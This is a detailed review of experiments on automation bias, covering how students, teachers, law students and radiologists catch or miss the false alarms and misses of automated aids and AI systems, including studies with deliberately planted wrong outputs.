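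Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce (its false negatives), while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's six wrong instructions (its false positives). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The omission result is the stronger of the two because it has a baseline. The unaided students noticed almost all of these events, so the aid must account for most of the misses. Skitka had no such comparison for wrong instructions, since the unaided group received none. The scoring was also generous in both cases. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event, and a student who did not react to a wrong instruction got the same credit as one who checked the gauge and rejected it.

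On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they no longer saw checking as their job. Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong.

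Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify instructions had no clear effect. Students trained on both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. One explanation is that trained people remember to check when they see an instruction, but have nothing to prompt them when an event is unannounced. The result for pairs also casts doubt on rules that add a second person, such as the AI Act's double check on biometric matches, although the Act requires each person to confirm the match separately and these pairs shared a screen.

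Newer experiments have found similar rates of following wrong advice. Participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) agreed with an aid on 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the rate was 68%, down from 85% in an earlier study of the same kind. These figures don't distinguish false alarms from misses.

### Aids that cry wolf and aids that stay silent

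Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether each kind of error damages only its own kind of trust. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on only 60% of trials, and each alert made only one kind of error. In the 80 trials that counted, one alert raised 32 false alarms and missed none of the 40 out-of-range readings, while the other missed 32 of those readings and raised no false alarms. Students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

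| Group | Skill at detecting failures (d′) | Time to respond on trials with a true alarm | Aid's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | – |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.41 s | – |
| Aid with false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s | 65% of false alarms |
| Aid with misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s | 95% of misses |

The aid that missed failures affected only reliance. When it sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid, because they knew its alarms were always real. When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and found nearly all the failures. The aid with false alarms did more harm. Students using it took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with the perfect aid, and they detected failures less well than students with no aid.

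False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, which Meyer's analysis does not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until it raised an alarm. Yet before anything had happened in a trial, their average error on the joystick task was 243, compared with 182 for users of the aid with misses, 98 for those with a perfect aid and 131 for those with no aid. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that the students who got false alarms were watching the gauge when they had no need to. They also cite *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues in which frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other work.

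A less troubling explanation is that the students looked at the gauge early as sensible preparation. The aid with false alarms gave an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, 32 of them falsely, so a student starting a trial could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that these students decided more slowly than other groups, which is evidence against it but doesn't rule it out. The false alarms changed where the students looked, but their answers showed no loss of trust in the aid's silence. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid.

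Dixon and colleagues offer two other explanations, that frequent alerts are distracting in themselves and that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Someone who keeps seeing one kind of error may decide that the whole system is unreliable.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested the idea about noticeability. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each image they saw either a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"), so the aid always gave a signal. After each answer they learned whether they had been right. For some students the green cues were right 90% of the time and the red cues either 75% or 95% of the time. For the rest, the red cues were right 90% of the time and the green cues either 75% or 95%.

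To measure compliance and reliance, Wiczorek and colleagues compared each person's criterion for saying "threat" with and without cues. The error rate of green cues did not affect how people treated red ones. But when a quarter of the red cues were wrong, people gave no weight to the green cues, although nine in ten of those were right. This asymmetry appeared even though people could see both kinds of error equally well. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alarms. Alternatively, people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of a faulty system makes them stop trusting its green cues.

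The evidence is mixed. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger rise in false alarms. According to Drnec and colleagues, false alarms strongly affect reliance only when fewer than about 75% of alarms are correct. The safest conclusion is that people who encounter many false alarms may also start checking when the system raises no alarm, at least when a check takes only a glance.

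Students in the digit task also did worse than they would have by copying every cue, as people often do in these experiments. Wiczorek and Meyer's 2019 experiment tested whether feedback helps. Eighty students sorted products with an aid that was either better than they were at the task (90% correct) or worse (70% correct). Without feedback, they used the better aid too little. Feedback after each decision increased their trust in it and improved their results. Students relied on the worse aid when they should have ignored it, and feedback did not stop this.

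### Telling people the false-alarm rate

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing whether accurate information makes scrutiny more equal. In a simulated search for naval mines, seventy people recruited at a Canadian university looked at sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. An automatic system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. In one block of 100 images, it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In another, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. It was right on 83% of images in both blocks, so only the mix of errors changed. Half of the participants were told beforehand which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate.

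Doubling the false-alarm rate did not significantly lower trust in the system. It made people who had not heard the rate slightly more willing to report a mine (their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01), which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. People who had heard the rate kept nearly the same criterion in both blocks (1.12 and 1.09), and they also trusted the system more.

The drift took the uninformed group slightly closer to the ideal criterion. When half the images contain a mine and both mistakes matter equally, the best value is near 0, so a criterion above 1 is very cautious. Knocton and colleagues nevertheless regard the drift as undesirable because mines were equally common in both blocks. Information made people's judgment steadier but not more accurate. The system itself was of little use to them, since after some practice they were right on 84% of images without it, compared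 with 81% and 82% with it.

Two features of the design may explain why the experiment found no cry-wolf effect. Participants received no feedback in the main blocks, and as novices they may not have recognised a false alarm when they saw one. Most alarms were also correct, since 79% of the boxed images contained a mine even at the higher false-alarm rate. The script said that the system would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates for mine-free images, so the true share of all trials was half as large. Because Knocton and colleagues calculated one criterion for all images together, their results can't show whether informed participants caught more false alarms, more misses or neither.

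### Which error people judge to be worse

The older experiments suggest that false alarms harm people's work more than misses do, but people who judge a system without working with it can consider misses worse. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. In each experiment, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The original image appeared next to the highlighted one, which made most mistakes fairly easy to see.

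In the experiment that compared the two errors, participants gave flawless detection an average score of 95. Sequences in which the AI also highlighted an object, such as a safety vest or a poster, scored 79, and those in which it missed a person scored 65. Much of the gap between the two errors came from where the missed people were. Misses scored 38 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 80 when the person was off the tracks and far away. Müller's experiment had almost no false alarms on the tracks, so the fair comparison is between mistakes beside them. There, participants rated misses lower than false alarms close to the train (69 against 78) but about the same at greater distances.

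Participants considered the danger of a mistake when rating the AI, even though the instructions said that it could not assess danger and that its only task was to find people. This reaction is reasonable when a train is involved, but a safety auditor who did the same would underrate a detector that fails near the tracks no more often than elsewhere. In another of the experiments, adding a false alarm to a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the rating only from 72 to 65. A false alarm on its own had lowered it by 16 points, so people seem to mind a false alarm less once they have seen a worse error.

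These ratings are compatible with the results of Dixon and colleagues. A false alarm interrupts someone working alongside an aid, whereas someone watching a recording loses nothing by it and can think about who might be hit. Müller also notes that earlier studies mostly used difficult detection tasks, and that one study with easy tasks found similar effects on trust for both errors. The low ratings for dangerous misses lend some support to the idea that people fear misses more, but we can't tell from them whether anyone would search harder for misses.

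Recent surveys provide less evidence on this than their subjects suggest, because they don't ask people to weigh false positives against false negatives. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found that Finns generally tolerate false positives when software screens air passengers, though their views varied with the travel context and with gender. The survey assumed that a human check always clears an innocent traveller, which makes a false positive seem less harmful. It did not ask about missed criminals or terrorists, and according to its limitations section, a known miss, such as a successful attack, might change people's minds. Freel et al. (2025) likewise varied only false positives in their study of trust in an image classifier.

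In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how much accuracy they would give up for faster benefit decisions. The general public accepted modest losses in accuracy, but people who claim benefits were less willing to accept AI. An agency that set its error rates by average opinion would therefore follow the preferences of the people with the least to lose.

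### From students to working reviewers

The aids in these experiments erred far more often than the systems most reviewers work with. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students caught 95% of misses, but they knew to expect them, and a failure had occurred in 44% of the cases where the aid gave no alarm. Skitka's aid missed six events in 100, and her students caught 59% of them. The two tasks differ in other ways, but people probably catch fewer misses as misses become rarer. In the earlier example of a system looking for rare cases, only 0.7% of clearances were wrong, so a reviewer of that system would probably catch less than 59% of its misses.

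The experiments resemble ordinary work more closely when it comes to false alarms. In the same example, 64% of flags were wrong, a larger share than in Dixon's experiment, so a cry-wolf effect is a realistic worry wherever real cases are rare. The finding that false alarms also make people check cases the system hasn't flagged may not apply as well outside the laboratory. Dixon's students could check by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas a caseworker would have to open a file and read it.

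Most of these experiments also included a signal in half of their trials, and those that paid participants by points deducted the same number for a false alarm as for a miss. No one lost a job and no patient died because of a participant's mistake. Sessions often lasted about an hour, which is too short to form the habits that reviewers develop over a career, and many experiments gave feedback after every trial, which working reviewers rarely get.

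Excluding participants can also affect the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested 36 students with aids of different quality and dropped four from the analysis who had been wrong more than half the time on difficult items when the more reliable aid misled them. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. That may be true, but such people would still be reviewing cases in a real office, so an experiment that removes them will underestimate how often a wrong output goes uncorrected.

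Experience and higher stakes don't necessarily solve the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which airline-style displays falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

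In another simulator study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never been on the display, so a reviewer's account of having checked a case is weak evidence that they did.

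## Experiments in which professionals check deliberately wrong AI outputs

Most people in the simulator studies were students watching gauges and images. Goulas and colleagues instead tested professionals on grading, a task from their own job. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece through official school mailing lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher reviewed one exercise in their own subject, with its list of right and wrong answers and the proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The survey took about seven minutes and earned a €0.50 donation to charity.

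A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of four groups, which combined the two errors (too harsh or too lenient) with the two labels (a colleague or an AI grading system). The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 in place scored 3, and one who gave the fair mark scored 0.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Said to come from | Average distance from the fair mark | Share of the three-point error removed |
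|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | a colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh | 8 | an AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient | 2 | a colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient | 2 | an AI | 1.81 | 40% |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up on average 0.20 points further from the fair mark, on a ten-point scale, than those who thought it came from a colleague. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The 22% in the paper's abstract is this adjusted difference divided by the average distance under the human label. The unadjusted difference is about 14% of that distance.

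When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The adjusted estimate is −0.11 (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), so the AI label could have had a larger effect on lenient marks than it did on harsh ones. Testing whether the label matters more for harsh marks requires comparing the two effects directly. They differ by 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if we treat them as independent, so chance could produce a difference of that size. Goulas and colleagues report that a single model of all four groups did find a significant difference. Still, the evidence that the label affects harsh marks is stronger than the evidence that it affects them more than lenient ones.

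The researchers registered the experiment before it began. The public part of the registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and lenient marks. Part of the registration is private, so the researchers may have planned the split between harsh and lenient marks from the start, but outsiders can't confirm this.

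### Which errors the teachers corrected more

The 22% figure compares an AI with a colleague when both are too harsh, not the AI's harsh errors with its lenient ones. On average, teachers corrected the AI's harsh errors more, removing 47% of the error when it was too harsh and 40% when it was too lenient. For a colleague's marks, the figures were 54% and 36%. The AI label therefore narrowed the difference in correction between harsh and lenient errors from 0.55 points to 0.23, mostly because teachers corrected harsh marks less.

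According to Monash University's account, teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source. That is accurate, but the average mark given by teachers in those groups was still nearly two points from the fair mark, even though a list of right and wrong answers was on the screen.

Generous marking could explain much of this without any difference in scrutiny. Suppose a teacher gives almost any piece of work a 6. That teacher is two points off when the fair mark is 8 and four points off when it is 2, so they would look much better at correcting harsh errors than generous ones. Before the experiment, the teachers gave a sample exercise an average mark of about 6.6. Some also wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they mark. These teachers may not accept that one right answer out of five deserves only a 2.

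The experiment had no group that saw no proposed mark, so we can't tell how much of the remaining distance came from the misleading 5. Every proposed mark was wrong, so we also can't tell whether the teachers who changed the mark most would have changed correct marks too. A follow-up registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, is designed to address both problems. Of the 1,500 teachers planned for the study, some will see no AI suggestion, and the others will see suggestions that vary in accuracy. The registry entry reports no results.

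A smaller experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) already has some of these features. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They first scored every video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

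The raters caught 51% of the planted scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They could clearly tell correct scores from wrong ones, although they let about half of the errors pass. The gap between 51% and 40% is less certain, because it rests on only nine inflated scores and 17 deflated ones, and the inflated ones may have been easier to spot. The 10% figure combines high and low scores, so it doesn't show whether the raters were generally more suspicious of high scores, which would lead them to catch more inflated scores but also object to more deserved ones.

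The correct answers are less firmly established here than in the Greek experiment, because one researcher set them after reading the raters' individual scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. To limit this problem, Dong and colleagues dropped eight of the 34 planted errors, including cases where the raters had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

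These raters noticed lenient errors more often, whereas the Greek teachers moved further towards the fair mark when the error was harsh. The results need not conflict, because a tendency to mark generously helps a teacher correct a harsh mark but has less influence on whether a rater reports disagreeing with a score.

### What the teachers thought of the grader

After entering their own mark, the Greek teachers rated whoever had proposed the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The analysis multiplies an estimate of how much the AI label changed a rating by an estimate of how much the distance from the fair mark varied with that rating. The product is the "indirect effect", the part of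 the label's influence that could have passed through that opinion.

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.22 points through perceived ability and 0.14 through perceived responsibility. The researchers calculate these as 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.30. The shares add up to more than 100% because the analysis takes one rating at a time, and teachers who thought the grader able usually rated it well in other ways too. The other three ratings had no clear indirect effect. For lenient marks, all five indirect effects were negative, between −0.14 and −0.30. The researchers conclude that teachers accept a strict AI they consider competent and accountable, but distrust a generous one. This fits the theory that reviewers defer to a machine only in the direction they trust it.

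The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the label mattered. The computer chose which label each teacher saw, so the groups should be alike in other respects, but it didn't assign the teachers' opinions of the grader. Teachers who think highly of a grader may also be less attentive or stricter markers, and either trait could explain why they left a harsh mark alone. The teachers also rated the grader after deciding on the mark, so a teacher who had just accepted the 5 might justify that decision by rating its source as able. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge this and call the analysis suggestive.

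The ratings also fit the explanation badly. On average, teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, perceived ability can explain the larger errors under that label only if teachers corrected a grader less when they thought it less able, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Rigissa Megalokonomou said of this tension in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

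Megalokonomou told Monash University that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The paper's evidence is that the colleague's lead over the AI in perceived ability was smaller for harsh marks. But teachers rated the AI much the same whether it was harsh or lenient, so the lead seems to have shrunk because they thought less of a harsh colleague. Perhaps teachers were quick to overrule a colleague who seemed unkind to a student, and had no such reaction to a machine. In that case the 22% would partly measure how firmly teachers correct each other. Second readers in breast screening have overturned AI decisions more often than colleagues' decisions, so an AI label does not always produce more deference than a human one.

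Claims about which teachers deferred most need similar caution. For harsh marks, the label's effect was largest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those confident with technology (0.49). It was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons. The figures also measure the difference between two labels, so a group could show a large effect because it corrects colleagues unusually well. They don't establish that younger, highly educated teachers leave the most AI errors in place.

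Goulas and colleagues propose a better test of the explanation, which would change what teachers believe about the AI, for example by showing some of them a good track record and others a poor one. They have also registered a training trial, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, in which teachers will see AI marks that vary randomly in strictness. The trial could show whether training reduces deference to harsh marks in particular.

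### Accepting flags and finding what they miss

A teacher can correct a proposed mark up or down, but flags point only to possible false positives. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing such flags at a company that makes video adverts with AI. A second set of AI models, which the researchers call judges, checks each scene for errors such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. Five of the company's reviewers went through 120 adverts, accepting or rejecting each flag and adding problems the AI had missed. The researchers planted no errors, so the mistakes were the AI's own.

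The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags that said the product looked wrong. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 46%. Precision depends on how common real defects are, and the reviewed adverts probably had more of them, since the AI flagged 70% of their scenes against 47% in the labelled set. The gap between 75% and 46% therefore isn't enough to conclude that the reviewers approved many false flags.

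In the labelled set, the AI flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 sound ones. If its error rates were the same in the reviewed adverts, a flag rate of 70% would mean that about 65% of scenes were defective and about 84% of flags were correct, so accepting 75% of flags would be slightly too sceptical. But when two reviewers later checked 60 of the adverts with the flags hidden, they marked the product wrong in only 26% of scenes. If that were the true share, at most 38% of the flags on those adverts could have been right, and the reviewers had accepted far too many. Nobody labelled these scenes independently, so Agarwaal and colleagues can't say how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

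The flags changed what people reported. One reviewer saw the same 60 adverts twice, about two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the flags showing and 19% with them hidden. Either the flags revealed defects the reviewer would have missed, or the reviewer went along with the AI. Reviewers didn't accept every flag. They accepted 90% of flags for garbled text on a product but 61% of those for a wrong shape, colour or logo, and they rejected 153 of 187 flags for mispronounced words.

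The AI's misses are harder to judge. Among scenes that more than one reviewer saw, reviewers reported a product defect that the AI had not flagged in 29. Only one reviewer reported it in 26 of those 29, compared with 30 of 260 flagged scenes. The other reviewers may have overlooked real defects, or the one who reported a defect may have been wrong.

The review page did help people look beyond the flags in one respect, because they had to answer a question about every type of problem, whether or not the AI had found any. Reviewers reported a problem with the script in 88 reviews. In 60 of those, the AI had found nothing wrong with the script, so a page with questions only about flagged problems would have left that question out. Requiring an answer is an easy way to prompt reviewers to look for false negatives, although it doesn't show them where one might be.

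### A lower threshold or better judgment

When AI advice leads people to report more problems, they may have become better at telling real problems from false ones (higher sensitivity) or more willing to report a problem (a lower criterion). In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory to separate the two. Their 290 participants were members of the British public recruited online, not professionals. Each judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, a question with a known answer. The sets included misleading words, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

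One group worked without AI. Three groups received the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" assistant that let participants explore the evidence and its uncertainties but made no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ clearly between the groups, but the criterion did. It fell from a baseline of 1.16 by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, by 0.34 with an explanation added, and by 0.21 with the exploration tools, which means that participants in these three groups were more willing to say that a theme was present.

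With the hypothesis-driven assistant, the criterion fell by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller argue that such designs preserve people's own standard of evidence. The data support this only weakly, because the difference between 0.09 and the 0.19 for a plain recommendation is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. The hypothesis-driven assistant was also slower to use, at about 49 seconds per puzzle against 29.

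The shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may have been an improvement. At the cautious baseline criterion of 1.16, someone with a d′ of 1 would recognise only 25% of real themes and accept 5% of false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. If real and false themes were equally common, this person would make fewer errors overall. The shift would do harm where a false "yes" is much worse than a false "no", as in their example of a forensic analyst identifying a suspect.

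They also report that experts are as susceptible as novices, meaning that participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. This tells us little about forensic analysts with years of practice.

In an experiment on court work, by contrast, AI advice reduced both kinds of error. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check that the company claiming the debt has met the legal requirements. The assistant checks seven of these, such as whether the claim is recent enough, flags any that the evidence does not support, and quotes the passages it relied on. A false positive here can delay a valid claim, while a false negative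 harms the defendant, because a missed defect can leave them with a judgment for money they may not owe.

The participants were 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Trained law students had already reviewed each case three times, and the researchers treated the conclusion reached in at least two of those reviews as the correct answer.

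In the cases used, five of the seven requirements had defects. For these five, the published rates imply that students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected a requirement about 130 times. Students with it caught 75 defects and wrongly rejected a requirement about 70 times. Precision, the share of rejections that were right, rose for all five requirements. Recall, the share of defects caught, held steady or rose for four and fell by one case for the fifth. Being more or less willing to reject can't by itself reduce both kinds of error, so the students' judgment seems to have improved. Students with the assistant also worked about 26% faster.

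The study's design may explain some of this. When a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied, so the slower, unaided group could have missed some defects only because time ran out. Worledge and colleagues also warn that, because there were so few defects, some of the changes in recall reflect only one or two cases.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though for several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The published analysis combines false flags with missed defects, so it doesn't show which the students were more likely to catch. Fewer errors of both kinds remained at the end, but much of that could be because the students followed an assistant that was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement.

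Court staff may respond differently because they tend to approve too much, whereas the unaided students rejected too much. In one of the researchers' samples, the court had granted all 92 requests, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, so they might use the flags to find defects they now miss, or they might check only the flagged requirements and trust the rest. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

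## Radiologists reading scans alongside wrong AI results

In radiology, a biopsy or years of follow-up can often settle whether a scan contained a cancer, so researchers don't need the kind of reviewer vote that the court study relied on. In multi-reader studies, several radiologists read the same old scans, whose outcomes are known, with and without AI, usually weeks apart so that they forget the cases. A typical example, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and tracked the readers' eye movements.

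Because the diagnoses are known, this design gives true catch rates, and the unaided readings provide a baseline for judging the AI's influence. But as in the laboratory experiments, half the scans may show disease, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening, and no patient's treatment depends on the radiologists' answers.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same mammograms to two groups of readers, one with CAD and one without. When CAD had missed a cancer, readers using it reported cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Because the groups contained different people, some of that gap may reflect differences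 in skill.

### Planted errors in chest X-rays

Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw a "normal" or "abnormal" label that supposedly came from an AI, but one of the researchers had chosen every label. Of the 90 labels, 78 were right, eight were false positives and four were false negatives. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers analysed results from only five because the sixth had doubted the cover story.

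| | Cancers labelled "normal" (4 X-rays) | Clean X-rays labelled "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong decisions with AI | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Increase | 30.3 points | 34.6 points |
| Catch rate with AI | 67% | 14% |
| Share of otherwise correct readings lost | 31% | 71% |

The two increases are similar in percentage points, but the false labels eliminated a much larger share of the radiologists' correct readings on the clean X-rays. Without AI, the radiologists were correct on 97.3% of the cancers, and the false label lowered that by 30.3 points, or 31%. They were correct on only 48.6% of the clean X-rays without AI, so a drop of 34.6 points eliminated 71% of their correct readings.

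False clearances influenced the radiologists more than false flags did, even though false flags turned more correct readings into wrong ones. The four cancers were easy to see, but the radiologists were evenly split on the clean X-rays, so even a small influence could change their readings. Signal detection theory accounts for this difference by converting the percentages into standard deviations. On that scale, the false "normal" label shifted radiologists about 1.5 standard deviations towards "no follow-up", and the false "abnormal" label shifted them about 1.0 towards "follow-up".

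These results come from about 20 readings of the missed cancers and 40 of the false flags. The 95% confidence interval for the unaided error rate on the clean X-rays runs from 19% to 82%. The experimenters also told the radiologists that the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, which gave them good reason to order a CT scan when in doubt. Most of the labels were right, and in those cases the radiologists did better with them than without.

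### Records, boxes and heatmaps

The three sessions with AI used the same labels but different instructions. In one, the experimenter said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete it. Radiologists ordered follow-up for 86.0% of the false flags when they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. For the missed cancers, the error rates were 33.0% and 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower error rates with deletion fit the blame model of McLaughlin and Spiess, since a deleted result can't be used against someone who overrode it. But the drop for false flags was only 5.5 percentage points, so fear of leaving a record explains little of the deference in this experiment. It might explain more in a hospital, where a radiologist can be sued.

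In the last session, the record stayed in the file, and a box marked the suspect area whenever the AI label was "abnormal". Errors on the cancers the AI missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, although those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the flagged X-rays, leaving more attention for the others. However, this session always came after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so practice might also explain the improvement.

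The order of sessions creates the same difficulty in an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with advice plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI focused on. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one risk category. When the advice came before the radiologist's own decision, radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The published rates combine overly alarming and overly reassuring advice, so we can't tell whether heatmaps help more with one than the other.

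### When the AI marks nothing

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI product's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The product marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and put false marks on 14 clean ones.

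| | Right without AI (median reader) | Right with AI (median reader) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Clean mammograms the AI marked | 21% | 39% |

With the AI, the typical reader caught 39% of its false positives and 39% of its false negatives, so a study without an unaided round would have reported equal scrutiny. Comparison with the unaided round shows that the two kinds of error had opposite effects. When the AI missed cancers, the typical reader also missed nearly half of those they would have found unaided. When it wrongly marked clean mammograms, readers judged them more accurately than they did unaided.

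AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that may explain this odd result. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram unaided. Only two did after the AI had put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A reader who was already worried about a spot may find a score of 35 reassuring. Alternatively, the AI may have made readers less willing to recall anyone, which would make them both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Checking whether readers also recalled fewer women whose clean mammograms the AI had left unmarked would help test this, but the set contained only six such mammograms.

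Eye tracking showed that on the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain all the lost detections, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it. On the falsely marked mammograms, each pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes this as a "more superficial review" of the false marks, but readers were right more often on these scans, so looking less did not make their decisions worse.

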